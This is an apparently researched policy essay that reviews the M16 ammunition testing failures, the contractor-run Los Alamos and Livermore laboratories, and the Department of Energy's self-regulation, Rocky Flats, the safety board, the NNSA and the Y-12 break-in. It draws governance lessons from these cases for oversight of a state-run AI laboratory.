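Frankford also gave at least one good warning that the Army did not act on. In October 1964 it identified the hardness of the brass cartridge case as a cause of some malfunctions and recommended a way to measure that hardness. The project manager saw no need for mandatory limits because properly made cases were not rupturing. He asked for another look in mid-1967, after the Marines had trouble extracting Federal's cartridges. Frankford found that the cases were softer than those in earlier lots, and Federal agreed to return to its former hardness pattern.

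One advantage of public ownership was that the Army could impose a new test faster on plants it owned. Under Frankford's plan of August 1967, the government-owned, contractor-operated plants at Lake City and Twin Cities had to start hardness testing on all later lots, while private manufacturers would get guidance for six months before the standard became mandatory.

But Frankford also made mistakes. In May 1966, after a test meant to simulate extreme climate and use, it advised that the cartridge needed no changes. That month it also recommended another DuPont powder, IMR 8208M, to replace the earlier ones. The project manager approved the powder on 17 May, the same day that Springfield Armory approved the new buffer, which later proved to work poorly with it. Two capable public laboratories had each assessed one part of the system, but nobody had made sure the parts worked together.

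### The Panama test

The best evidence on the powders comes from a test that the Defense Department's Weapons Systems Evaluation Group ran in Panama in January 1968. *M16 Rifle System Reliability and Quality Assurance Evaluation* (Bruno, Krause and colleagues, 1968) reanalysed the results for the Army. The testers fired about 5,700 rounds from each rifle in conditions meant to resemble Vietnam: a sandy beach with salt spray, a swamp, a rain forest and dusty uplands. All the M16s had the new buffer. Some of the ammunition contained ball powder and some DuPont's IMR powder. The testers also fired M14s for comparison.

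The M16 malfunctioned 1.955 times per 1,000 rounds with ball powder and 4.812 times with IMR powder. The risk of a malfunction changed as firing went on, so the study also estimated the chance of firing a given number of rounds without one.

| Rifle and powder | First 100 rounds without a malfunction | First 1,000 rounds without a malfunction | 100 rounds without another after the first malfunction |
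|---|---|---|---|
| M16, ball powder | 89% | 38% | 68% |
| M16, IMR powder | 51% | 20% | 34% |
| M14, ball powder | 82% | 34% | 73% |

These figures do not show that the new powder was better than the old one, though people sometimes read them that way. The IMR powder used in Panama was IMR 8208M, not the IMR 4475 of the original cartridge. The new buffer also favoured ball powder, because the Army had adopted that buffer to slow a mechanism that ball powder drove too fast. In Frankford's test with the old buffer, ball powder had done worse.

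The reanalysis explains how both results can be true. Ball powder made the rifle fire 113 rounds a minute faster on average. Rifles that cycled slowly more often failed to feed and chamber a round, while those that cycled fast more often failed to fire, extract and eject. Malfunctions were fewest near the middle of the speed range. In factory endurance tests, where most IMR firings used the old buffer and most ball firings used the new one, the two powders were about equally reliable. The Army's main error was therefore to change the powder in 1964 without first checking how it affected the rifle. These findings call for some caution because the study team included staff from the commands responsible for the rifle and its ammunition, although its chairman came from a separate Army research centre.

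### Safeguards on paper

The M16 programme had numerical limits, a committee representing all the services, and factory tests, and each failed in a different way. The Army relaxed the limits when the powder and the rifle could not meet them, and the committee accepted the change to the firing rate.

Colt fired every rifle before delivery and put one from each production lot through a 6,000-round endurance test. But until the new buffer arrived, Colt used only ammunition loaded with IMR powder in these tests, while many soldiers were already firing ammunition loaded with ball powder. Bruno and colleagues found that even later, rifles averaged 1,922 rounds per malfunction in the factory's firing test and 296 in Panama. The rifle specification also lacked definite rejection criteria, so Colt could keep resubmitting rifles that had failed.

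Army rules required a coordinated plan for the main engineering and service tests of a new weapon but made almost no provision for testing later changes. The system was better suited to weapons the Army had developed itself than to commercial ones like the M16. The project manager, who was also responsible for getting rifles and ammunition delivered, often ordered tests and received the results without his superiors knowing. Under the four tests of a higher standard, the programme had written rules but no enforcer outside the chain of command.

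The Army did stop once, in September 1963, when the Army Staff rejected the proposed limits on primer sensitivity because a cartridge might fire by accident as the bolt closed. The Munitions Command had to suspend its purchase of a million rounds until the services agreed on a lighter firing pin, which the Defense Department approved in December. The decision came from above the project manager, before the war made the rifle urgent. By 1965 troops in Vietnam wanted more firepower immediately, and the panel concluded that this demand had left too little time for thorough testing.

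The Army had begun to change the system by 1968. According to the U.S. Army's *Review and Analysis of the Army Organizational Structure and Management Practices* (1968), representatives of users, trainers and logistics staff would vote at major weapon reviews. The command that represented users would also approve the plan for service tests. New rules required the Army's test command to evaluate every proposed improvement independently. These reforms added checks on project managers' decisions, but the people doing the checking still worked for the Army.

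A state AI lab could repeat both the factory's mistake and the project manager's. Its testers might approve a model with one set of tools and permissions, and another department might then deploy it with more. Testing the version that people will use would address this. Avoiding the project manager's mistake would require an enforcer with the power to halt work, which the assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI lack.

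### The closure and its cost

In November 1974, several years after the M16 controversy, the Army announced that it would close Frankford. It estimated that the closure would save about $22 million a year and have a one-time cost of $33 million, which the savings would cover in 18 months. The GAO later found a one-time cost of $66 million reasonable, twice the Army's estimate. Closing Frankford could still save money, but it would take three years to recover the cost if the estimate of annual savings was correct.

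The arsenal closed in 1977. Its work on small-calibre ammunition and on fire control, the equipment for aiming weapons, went mainly to Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey. Employees whose jobs moved could follow them, but the Army could not make them go, and those who stayed in Philadelphia had to retire or find other work. The Army kept Frankford's functions in public hands, but it could keep the expertise only to the extent that experienced people moved too. Test procedures and hardness records are easy to transfer, but an engineer who remembers why an earlier batch of cartridges failed is harder to replace. Neither cost estimate included the loss of that knowledge.

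## Los Alamos and Livermore: government labs run by contractors

The US government owned the Springfield and Frankford factories and employed their workers. It also owns the country's nuclear weapons design laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, but contractors run them, an arrangement known as government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO). The University of California ran both for more than half a century.

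The government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) lab is an obvious model for a state AI lab. It lets a government own a dangerous technology while a contractor hires people who would never join the civil service. It also divides responsibility for safety between the government in Washington, which owns the lab, and the contractor on site, which employs the staff. The history of Los Alamos shows how each responded when safety failed.

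### Why a university ran a bomb laboratory

General Leslie Groves, who headed the wartime atomic bomb project, wanted a military laboratory with scientists in uniform. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist he chose as director, agreed at first, according to *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost*, an anniversary article from Los Alamos. But most of the scientists Oppenheimer needed were already doing war research at universities, and as civilians they could choose their jobs. Two leading physicists, Robert Bacher and I. I. Rabi, balked at working in a military laboratory.

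*The University of California and the Mobilization of Science for National Defense* (Seidel, 1992) describes the compromise. In February 1943 Groves and James Conant, a civilian science administrator, promised that the laboratory would start on a "strictly civilian basis" under a contract with the university. The staff would become commissioned officers later, when the work grew more dangerous, but not before January 1944. Bacher came, but he submitted a resignation that would take effect on the day of the change, which the Army never made.

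Groves and Oppenheimer had already chosen the site, the equipment and many of the people when they met Robert Underhill, the secretary of the university's governing board, to negotiate the contract. Underhill was not told what the laboratory was for, only that it would never have more than 250 people or an annual budget above $7.5 million. For security reasons, the university had nobody at Los Alamos with authority comparable to Oppenheimer's or the military commander's.

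After the war the university tried to leave. Its president, Robert Gordon Sproul, said in 1946 that he would be very happy to be rid of "bomb making, plutonium, and New Mexico". Ernest Lawrence, the university's most famous physicist, helped change the board's mind. He wanted the Atomic Energy Commission, the laboratory's new civilian owner, to pay for a $9.6 million particle accelerator, and the university's help at Los Alamos improved his chances. Under the arrangement of January 1948, the university would act as the commission's agent. Seidel concludes that it operated the weapons laboratories only in name, handling purchasing and personnel but not meaningfully directing the work.

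*History's Coils* (Pelfrey, 2018) recounts that a faculty committee had reached much the same view in 1970, when it called the university a "benevolent absentee landlord". The 1943 contract had solved a hiring problem by giving scientists an employer they trusted. A university could do the same for a state AI lab, since some researchers who would refuse to work for a defence department might accept a university post. But the contract did not make the university a capable supervisor of hazardous work.

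### Contract, fee and indemnity

Under the contracts, the government set the laboratories' goals, programmes and budgets, and the university decided how to carry out the work. The staff were university employees, so the Department of Energy, which later took over the laboratories, could not dismiss them. After a security scandal in 1999, the energy secretary demanded on camera that the director of Los Alamos fire several people, and the director refused. The civil service pay scale did not apply to the staff either. The university paid their salaries, and the government reimbursed the university.

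In practice the department interfered more than this division suggests. By 1995 a task force advising the energy secretary had concluded that the laboratories were virtually government-operated, because federal officials prescribed so much of how they worked. Pelfrey quotes a university negotiator who complained that the department wanted to tell individual scientists what to do on Monday and on Tuesday.

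The government reimburses the contractor for all reasonable costs that the contract allows and also pays it a fee. For decades this fee was a modest fixed sum, on the principle that the university should neither gain nor lose from a public service. The 1992 contracts introduced a larger fee that depended partly on performance. By the 2004 fiscal year, the maximum fee for Los Alamos was $8.7 million, of which $3.5 million was fixed. Even the maximum was less than 0.5% of the laboratory's operating costs, which were about $2 billion that year.

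The university also faced little financial risk from a nuclear accident. The Price-Anderson Amendments Act of 1988 requires the Department of Energy to indemnify its contractors, so the government pays the damages if an accident harms the public. According to an earlier department report, the indemnity covers anyone who might be legally liable, up to a statutory limit that was then $9.43 billion. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme to the end of 2065, according to CounselStack's notes on the statute.

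The Department of Energy (2023) argued that the indemnity protects the public, supports safe practice and has no adequate substitute. The indemnity does seem to protect the public, since no university could pay billions of dollars in damages. The claim about safe practice is harder to accept, because an operator that will not pay for an accident has less financial reason to prevent one. Congress partly addressed this problem in the same 1988 act by letting the department fine contractors that broke its nuclear safety rules.

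### The exemption from fines

The act then exempted seven contractors by name, including the University of California. Jones (2001) explained the reasoning to Congress on behalf of the GAO in *Views on Proposed Legislation on Civil Penalties for Nuclear Safety Violations*. In 1988 the laboratories' operators earned no fee beyond their costs, so they had no money from the contract to pay a fine. Legislators feared that universities would give up the work if they had to put their own assets at risk.

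The department still investigated violations and calculated fines, but it could not collect them. Between 1996 and February 2001 it assessed $937,500 in fines against the university for Los Alamos. The largest, $605,000, followed an accident that exposed eight workers to airborne plutonium. Five of them took in detectable amounts, and Jones reported that the accident was among the ten worst of its kind in the United States in over 40 years.

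In April 2003, the Los Angeles Times' *More Lapses Found at Los Alamos* reported two more uncollectable fines. One, for $220,000, was for unsafe storage of plutonium-contaminated waste. The other, for $385,000, covered several incidents, including one in which a worker cut through a contaminated pipe and seven people took in small amounts of plutonium. Together with the earlier penalties, the fines came to at least $1.54 million, which the university never had to pay.

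By then the original reason for the exemption had disappeared, because nearly all the contractors earned fees. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian nuclear operators, already fined non-profit organisations, though at lower rates. Congress ended the exemption in the energy act of 2005, according to the statutory notes on CustomsMobile. The federal rule reproduced by FindLaw still exempts the university's three laboratories, but only for violations under contracts signed before 8 August 2005. Under later contracts, a non-profit operator can be fined up to the total fees it earns in a year, according to the statute's text on GovInfo.

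When Congress introduced fines for security violations in 1999, with no exemption for universities, the university responded by negotiating to move more of its fee from the performance-based part to the fixed part. Jones warned that such shifts would undermine the policy of paying contractors for results. A government that hired an operator for an AI lab should expect the same response to any penalty it wrote into the contract.

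### Livermore as rival and reviewer

Livermore opened in 1952 as a branch of Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley. The Korean War and fear of a Soviet hydrogen bomb had persuaded the government that it needed a second weapons laboratory. According to Pelfrey, the case for a second laboratory was that Los Alamos and Livermore would compete for the best people and programmes, which would keep the country ahead of the Soviet Union.

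The rivalry also became useful for safety, especially after 1992, when the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons underground. Designers can no longer explode a warhead to find out whether it works or whether an ageing part has made it unreliable, so they depend on computer models, laboratory experiments and inspections. The people who designed a warhead have reasons to trust their own models, and colleagues who trained alongside them may make the same mistakes. A second laboratory with its own designers and computer codes can examine the same evidence and may find an error that the first one missed.

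As at Springfield, the reviewer has to be able to do the work it reviews. Two public AI labs might likewise test each other's models before use, and each would know from experience where the other's tests were likely to be weak.

The check has limits. Until 2006 the same university employed both sets of scientists, so the laboratories were rivals but not fully independent of each other. Reviewing a warhead design also reveals little about whether people handle plutonium safely. Livermore's plutonium building stopped work in January 2005 because of safety deficiencies, and federal officials did not approve a reduced restart until October.

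A second laboratory is expensive. In early 2003, the Los Angeles Times article *Fraud Confirmed at Los Alamos Laboratory* put the two labs' combined annual budgets at more than $3 billion. About $2 billion of that was for Los Alamos, which leaves more than $1 billion for Livermore. Duplication cost less than Livermore's whole budget, because Livermore also did work unrelated to checking Los Alamos, such as climate modelling. For AI, full duplication would mean paying for two frontier training programmes. Giving a second team access to the first lab's models would be much cheaper, but that team would gradually lose the knowledge that comes from building them.

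### The investigators fired in 2002

In 2002 Los Alamos employed two former law enforcement officers, Glenn Walp and Steven Doran, to investigate thefts and other security matters. They reported thefts of laboratory property. The laboratory fired them that November, soon after they had been in contact with the Department of Energy.

The department's inspector general, an internal watchdog who does not answer to the contractor, opened an inquiry that month into an alleged cover-up. The resulting report, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Operations at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2003), was released at the end of January and called the dismissals "incomprehensible". AP's *Official calls firing of whistleblowers 'incomprehensible'* reported that the inquiry also found the firings had discouraged other employees from raising concerns with management. The university rehired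 both men in January, and Walp was a consultant to the university president's office when he testified to Congress the next month.

The thefts were smaller than the headlines suggested. Auditors reviewed 170,000 transactions and found $3,000 in fraudulent purchases and $320,000 in costs that the contract might not allow. But the laboratory's director resigned, and 17 employees lost their jobs, lost management posts or moved to other work. Walp and Doran's case was not the only one. Joe Gutierrez, a Los Alamos auditor, had revealed that the laboratory was breaking the Clean Air Act, and the Labor Department upheld his complaint of retaliation despite several appeals by the university's lawyers.

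Public ownership did not prevent retaliation, but it allowed an official outside the laboratory to interview more than 60 people, read the records and publish a judgement within about ten weeks. No outsider had that power when OpenAI dismissed its three safety researchers.

### The stand-down of 2004

Peter Nanos, a retired vice admiral, took over as director of Los Alamos in January 2003. On 7 July 2004 staff reported two classified computer disks missing. A week later a laser that colleagues thought was off injured the eye of a student intern, who was not wearing the required protection. GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) reports that laboratory officials believed employees had ignored procedures in both cases and then tried to cover up what had happened. On 16 July Nanos suspended all but critical work across the laboratory.

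Multiple investigations confirmed that the disks had never existed, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA 2005), which runs the weapons laboratories within the Department of Energy. One of its senior officials told Congress that somebody had mishandled the bar codes used to identify disks. A later summary, GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory*, still lists "the loss of classified computer disks" among the reasons for the stand-down, although the laboratory had lost none. Its inventory was so poor that for weeks nobody could tell whether classified disks were missing or the records were wrong.

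Managers and federal officials sorted the laboratory's work into 384 activities and restarted them in order of risk.

| Risk | Activities | Examples | Who approved the restart | When almost all resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 341 | Administration, unclassified computing | A senior laboratory manager | By mid-August 2004 |
| Moderate | 25 | Light laboratory work | The director and the federal site manager | End of August to November 2004 |
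| High | 18 | Work with nuclear materials or classified disks | The same two, after an additional independent review | October 2004 to February 2005 |

Before a restart, staff had to examine their own work for hazards. They found 430 problems that had to be fixed before the restart and 3,047 that could be fixed afterward. The laboratory also destroyed about 15,000 classified disks and drives and moved the remaining 20,000 into 20 staffed vaults.

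Of the four tests of a higher standard, Los Alamos did best on a proven ability to stop. It interrupted nuclear weapons work, in some areas for up to ten months. Anthropic gave up much less when it suspended internet access for its internal evaluations.

But work that managers considered essential, including explosive tests for weapons programmes, continued during the stop under special federal supervision. Congressional staff learned that a technician in the radiation protection programme had received no retraining because that programme also counted as essential. In March 2005, about a month after the laboratory declared itself open again, three workers breathed in plutonium while cleaning a leaking waste tank, and the same technician had let them take off contaminated respirators.

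*A Review of Ongoing Management Concerns at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), a House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing record, lists further failures. The workers lacked training for such a contaminated space, and the air monitor stood outside the tank. The NNSA official, Jerry Paul, said the accident would probably not have happened if staff had kept the promises they made during the restart. In about three cases at that facility, people had signed statements confirming improvements they had not made, and federal overseers had not noticed.

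### What the stand-down cost and who paid

Los Alamos estimated that the stand-down cost $121 million, and NNSA estimated that it cost up to $370 million. The GAO accepted neither figure because the laboratory had not recorded how much time people spent on the stand-down.

The two methods differed mainly in how they treated work that had already restarted. Suppose a department costs $10,000 a day and 10% of its work is high-risk. Once the other work had resumed, the laboratory would count only $1,000 a day as a cost of the stand-down. NNSA would count the full $10,000 until the last high-risk activity restarted, plus a share of the laboratory's overheads. NNSA acknowledged that its method overstated the cost. The laboratory's figure was probably too low, because it left out overheads that would have raised it to about $155 million.

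Delays added to the cost. Sandia, another weapons laboratory, could not build 300 components at $75,000 each because Los Alamos could not supply the parts. A project to convert plutonium from old weapons lost $14 million and up to 18 months. Most other programmes had caught up by the end of fiscal year 2005, partly by giving scientists less time to analyse test results.

The government paid for nearly all of this, because the contract allowed the laboratory to stop work over serious safety concerns. In April 2005 NNSA said it intended to refuse to pay $14.3 million, more than half of it for staff pay during the first two days. The university was still contesting that sum in November.

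NNSA rated the laboratory's operations unsatisfactory, which cost the university $2.1 million of its fee, and then cut the fee by just over $3 million more. The university received $2.9 million of a possible $8.7 million. NNSA called this the largest fee reduction ever imposed on a national laboratory, but the $5.8 million shortfall was less than 5% of even the laboratory's own estimate of the cost.

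Reimbursement was useful because a bill of $121 million or more for the university would have given Nanos a strong reason to keep the laboratory open. An AI lab's contract should likewise reimburse its operator for the cost of halting a training run over a warning. The penalty should be for the failures that made the halt necessary, as the fee cut was. Refusing to pay staff for the first two days of a stand-down comes closer to punishing the decision to stop.

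### Morale and the case against stopping

Many scientists thought Nanos had overreacted. He had told them that some "cowboys" believed the rules did not apply to them, according to Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004). The laboratory suspended 19 employees over the disks and four over the laser accident. By mid-September it had fired four people and punished eight others.

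Brad Lee Holian, a theoretical physicist with 32 years at Los Alamos, compared accident records during the shutdown. He told Physics Today that Los Alamos had been the safest of the department's comparable laboratories since 2000 (*LANL Resumes Work, Morale Stays Low*, 2004). He said that a day each on safety and security might have been useful, but that two months made no sense. The federal site manager, however, told the GAO that Los Alamos was ten years behind other department facilities in its safety practices.

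The two sides may have been looking at different risks. Injury rates mostly reflect common accidents such as falls and burns. NNSA was more worried about warning signs of rare and much worse accidents, and laboratory data showed 98 reportable safety, security and environmental incidents in the year before the stand-down, up from 81 in fiscal 2002. Holian's comparison also came from two employees who opposed the shutdown. Still, the thousands of problems that staff found do not settle the argument, because the count shows little about how serious each one was. AI labs face a similar difficulty, because a model that causes no harm in everyday use may still fail badly in a rare situation.

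Anger at Nanos lasted well into 2005. Scientists attacked him on a blog, and in February they petitioned the university to remove him. Not everyone agreed, and one contributor wrote, "Nanos is not the problem. He is our punishment." John Holzrichter, a retired Livermore scientist who ran a foundation for young physicists, and others worried that new graduates would avoid the weapons laboratories and that experienced people would retire early. These predictions do not show how many people actually left or declined to come. The risk would be greater for a state AI lab, since its researchers could move to a private company for higher pay.

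### Companies join the university

The government had decided in 2003, before the stand-down, to open the Los Alamos contract to competition for the first time. It wanted bidders to bring in business partners, and to attract them it let bidders propose a maximum annual fee of between $53.4 million and $79.7 million, at least six times the old maximum. Performance would determine 70% of the fee. The contract would run for seven years, and good ratings could extend it by up to 13 more.

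The GAO thought the terms too generous. Los Alamos had a poor safety record, yet its new operator could earn an extra year with a score of 85%, while the operator of Sandia needed at least 90%.

In December 2005 the contract went to a consortium of the University of California, Bechtel, BWX Technologies and Washington Group International. *UC wins management of Los Alamos lab* (Su, 2005), an article in a University of California student newspaper, reported the result as a victory. GAO later described the university as having been replaced. Both were partly right, since the university had lost sole control but remained a partner. The consortium took over Los Alamos in June 2006, and a similar one, which also included the university and Bechtel, took over Livermore in 2007.

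### Whether safety improved

The new managers inherited the country's only facility authorised to handle every stage of plutonium work. In June 2013 the director, Charles McMillan, paused operations there over criticality safety, which means preventing accidental nuclear chain reactions. Putting too much plutonium too close together can start a reaction that could kill anyone nearby with a burst of radiation, though it would not explode like a bomb. Specialists calculate how much plutonium each workstation may hold and how far apart the pieces must be.

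In 2011 technicians had ignored such limits when they lined up eight plutonium rods to take a photograph. Many of the laboratory's criticality specialists then left, so it had too few people to check that operations were safe. The riskiest work did not resume for more than three years. McMillan's pause, like Nanos's stand-down, showed that a GOCO laboratory could stop important work. It also showed that the new managers had not fixed one of the most basic protections in a plutonium building in seven years.

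A worse failure followed in February 2014, when a drum of Los Alamos waste burst underground at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, the government's repository in southern New Mexico, and released radiation. People preparing the waste had mixed nitrate salts with an organic cat litter to soak up liquid, and the mixture could heat itself. In September, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General issued an alert, *Remediation of Selected Transuranic Waste Drums at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2014), on how the treatment of such drums might have contributed to the repository's shutdown. The repository did not resume burying waste until January 2017.

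This time the operator lost much more. *Los Alamos Lab Tripped Up by Another Hazardous Year* (Tabirian, 2016) reports that the consortium scored zero for operations and infrastructure in the 2014 fiscal year. The next year it scored 49%, two points short of what it needed for a contract extension. Its failings included an electrical explosion in May 2015 that left an employee in critical condition. NNSA let the contract run out, although it could have lasted until 2026. The lost years would have been worth $17 billion to $19 billion, but most of that would have gone on salaries, equipment and other reimbursed costs, so the partners' real loss was the annual fee.

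The 2005 competition therefore made failure more expensive for the operator, but there is little sign that it made Los Alamos safer over the next decade. A strict comparison is impossible because the amount and type of hazardous work changed. Even so, the plutonium pause and the burst drum were at least as serious as the incidents that had led to the university losing sole control.

In 2018 the contract passed to Triad National Security, a non-profit partnership that again includes the University of California. Each change of contractor replaced senior managers, but most of the workforce stayed on in the same buildings. Representative Diana DeGette had warned at the 2005 hearing that Los Alamos had changed its management many times before without solving the problem.

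## The US Department of Energy as owner and safety regulator

Los Alamos has had several operators, but the Department of Energy has owned it since 1977. The department also tells the laboratory what to produce, writes its nuclear safety rules and punishes violations. The owner of a state AI lab would likewise regulate its safety unless Congress gave the job to someone else.

### How the weapons sites stayed outside civilian licensing

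The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a single civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, in charge of nuclear work in the United States. Congress rewrote the act in 1954 to let private companies build reactors. It required those companies to get a licence from the commission, but exempted plants that contractors ran for the commission.

By the early 1970s, critics doubted that the commission could both promote nuclear power and regulate it. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave civilian licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which produces nothing itself. The weapons sites went to a separate agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, and they kept their exemption. Congress thus separated regulator from producer for electricity but not for weapons. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, a presentation by a department official (Sosson, 2026),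 quotes the act's current description of the energy secretary as "operator and regulator of the defense nuclear facilities".

The difference between the department and an independent regulator is clearest when somebody wants to start hazardous work. A company that wants to run a civilian reactor must convince the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which loses nothing if the reactor never opens. A contractor that wants to process plutonium at a weapons site writes a "safety basis", which analyses possible accidents and lists the controls against them. The contractor submits this for approval to the department, which also needs the plutonium work done on time.

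### Rocky Flats

The Rocky Flats plant near Denver made pits, the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons, from 1952 to 1989. The department owned it, and by the 1980s Rockwell International ran it. On 6 June 1989, more than 70 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency arrived with a warrant to search for evidence that the plant had illegally stored, treated and dumped hazardous waste.

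Department officials already knew about the problem. An internal memo from 1986, which the FBI cited in its warrant application, called some of the plant's waste facilities patently illegal. The department could have ordered changes or cut Rockwell's pay, but kept paying the company performance bonuses. It had also long argued that hazardous waste law did not apply to its weapons sites, until a federal court in Tennessee rejected that claim in 1984.

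Rockwell pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. Prosecutors charged no individuals, although some members of the grand jury later said they had wanted to. Officials had tolerated the violations to keep production going, but pit production stopped in 1989 and never resumed at Rocky Flats. The country has been trying to rebuild its capacity to make pits ever since. The government also paid about $7 billion to clean up the site between 1995 and 2005.

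The raid was possible only because environmental law, unlike nuclear safety, had outside enforcers. In 1990 the department disclosed that about 28 kilograms of plutonium had collected in the plant's ventilation ducts, creating a risk of an accidental chain reaction. No outside agency had the authority to inspect for that hazard and order the plant to remove it.

### A safety board that cannot give orders

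Congress had already begun to address the problem by creating the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in September 1988, although its first members did not take office until after the raid. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) traces the board's origins to a period when production took priority over safety in order to maintain a strong deterrent. Accidents at the civilian reactors at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl then led legislators to question whether the department could supervise itself.

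The board has five seats for nuclear safety experts, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. It has a staff of about 110, oversees about 100 facilities at ten sites, and keeps inspectors permanently at five of the sites. It does not oversee the design of weapons, the transport of nuclear explosives or the Navy's reactor programme.

The board can investigate, publish what it finds and make formal recommendations, but it cannot write rules, impose fines or halt work. The energy secretary must answer each recommendation in writing and may reject it. The board also reports to Congress every year on unresolved safety problems. Its influence therefore depends on whether the secretary would rather fix a problem than defend it in public.

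The board can use this influence on details that nobody else checks. In January 2024 it pointed out that Los Alamos had not analysed what would happen if a vehicle carrying radioactive material crashed off a steep cliff on the site. It also questioned the design of a plutonium plant at Savannah River in South Carolina, which relied on workers noticing a spill or fire and escaping before they received any radiation dose.

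But the department rejected the board's 2019 recommendation on protecting workers at Savannah River if an accident released tritium, a radioactive gas. The board could respond only by asking for an annual progress report.

The board also had internal problems. Assessments in 2018 found that its members had a divisive and dysfunctional relationship, and staff morale had collapsed. According to GAO, the board has since made most of the changes its reviewers recommended, and its score for staff engagement and satisfaction rose from about 39 out of 100 in 2017 to 70 in 2024.

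Under the four tests, the board provides outside scrutiny but not outside enforcement, much like METR at Anthropic. The board has an advantage over METR because its right of access comes from a statute rather than from the organisation it inspects.

### The external regulation debate of the 1990s

In 1995 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary asked an advisory committee whether the department should stop regulating itself. John Ahearne, a former chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Gerard Scannell, a former head of the federal workplace safety agency, led the committee. It concluded that outsiders should regulate essentially all aspects of safety at the department's nuclear facilities. It thought that either the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or a strengthened safety board could regulate nuclear safety.

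Supporters of external regulation argued that the public would not trust an agency that judged its own work, and that civilian operators already managed similar hazards under licence. A regulator with no production targets could also refuse permission without harming its own programme.

Opponents of outside regulation pointed out that many weapons buildings predated modern standards, so meeting licence conditions might require expensive rebuilding. A regulator could also close a plant that had no substitute, interrupting the supply of weapons. Classified work would need cleared inspectors, and each site would face two sets of rules during the transition. It was unclear whether the department or its contractor would hold the licence. Licensing the contractor would reopen that question at every change of operator, while licensing the department would mean one part of the government disciplining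 another.

O'Leary announced in late 1996 that the department would seek a law to transfer regulation in stages. Her successor, Federico Peña, chose to run trials first. In 1998 and 1999, Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff examined a research laboratory at Berkeley, a radiochemistry centre at Oak Ridge and a fuel storage basin at Savannah River as if they were licensing them. The commission concluded that it could regulate such sites with few changes and at modest cost. The department judged that the benefits did not justify the costs and difficulties, and Energy Secretary Bill Richardson dropped the plan in 1999.

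The trials did not include a plant that made or dismantled weapons, so they left the hardest case untested. A better test of the argument about old buildings had already begun in March 1997, when the commission took over safety regulation of two uranium enrichment plants from the 1950s, at Paducah in Kentucky and Portsmouth in Ohio, which the department had leased to a company. Both kept operating, partly because the commission accepted schedules for fixing problems instead of demanding full compliance on the first day. This shows that outside regulation does not have to mean closing every plant that falls short. Neither plant was making material for weapons by then, so they provide little evidence about regulation under secrecy or urgent military deadlines.

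In one respect, outside regulation would be easier for a new AI lab than for the department's plants, because Congress could require it before construction began. The plants had been running for decades before anyone proposed licensing them.

### The espionage scandal and the NNSA

While the department was deciding against external regulation, a spying case pushed Congress towards a different reform. In the mid-1990s, intelligence analysts began to suspect that China had obtained secrets about the W88, a compact warhead for submarine missiles. Investigators focused on Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos.

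Department officials had known of the suspicion since 1995, and the FBI opened an investigation of Lee in 1996. In 1997 the bureau's director told the department that the investigation no longer required keeping Lee in a sensitive post. The department and the laboratory could have removed Lee's access then, but did not do so until December 1998. By then Lee had copied large amounts of weapons code to unsecured computers and portable tapes.

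The government never charged Lee with espionage. It held him in solitary confinement for most of nine months, then accepted a guilty plea to one of 59 counts. The judge apologised for his treatment. In 2006 the government and five news organisations paid $1.6 million to settle his privacy lawsuit. Nobody has publicly established where China got its information, so the extent of the loss of secrets is unknown.

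In June 1999 a panel of the president's intelligence advisers, led by former senator Warren Rudman, published *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*. The report called the department "a dysfunctional bureaucracy that has proven it is incapable of reforming itself". Everyone in the department could point to someone else who was responsible for security. The panel described a broken door to a classified area that went unrepaired for nearly four years. It also found that officials had resisted a 1998 order from President Clinton to strengthen counterintelligence.

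The Rudman panel wanted a separate weapons organisation with a clear chain of command, either inside the department or outside it. Congress chose the milder option and created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) inside the department. The NNSA, which opened in March 2000, is "semi-autonomous", meaning that its staff take orders only from their own administrator, the secretary and the deputy secretary.

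This reform went against the lesson of Rocky Flats, where nobody outside the chain of command could enforce nuclear safety. Creating NNSA made the chain of command shorter and harder to interrupt. The department's safety experts could advise NNSA staff but not direct them. The department's enforcement office could investigate a weapons contractor, but the NNSA administrator, who was responsible for production, would issue the notice of violation.

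The new structure did not quickly fix security either. Within months of the agency's opening, Los Alamos could not find two hard drives that held weapons data, which later turned up behind a photocopier.

### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stores much of the country's highly enriched uranium, which can be used to make a simple type of atomic bomb. Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun named Megan Rice, cut through its fences and reached the outer wall of the two-year-old, $549 million storage building. They painted slogans, splashed human blood and hammered on the wall before a guard confronted them.

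The department's inspector general reported that a security camera covering the area had been broken for about six months. Guards had grown used to frequent false alarms. Guards inside the building heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance work.

The contractors and some of the federal staff who oversaw them knew about the broken equipment. The federal staff could have insisted on repairs, but the NNSA had recently told its site offices to rely more on contractors' own reports. One federal official told the inspector general that staff were to look at what contractors achieved and not at how they did it, an approach known as "eyes on, hands off". As a result, federal overseers at Y-12 watched a backlog of repairs that they thought it was not their job to manage. The Federation of American Scientists recommends a similar division between "the what" and "the how" for a national AI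 laboratory.

Nobody stole any uranium, and the guards' company lost its contract. The main problem was that three people with bolt cutters had been able to reach the building. A group with explosives would have had just as much time before the guards responded. At an AI lab, the equivalent would be a stranger reaching the machines that hold the model weights while the staff ignored the alarms.

### The verdict on the NNSA

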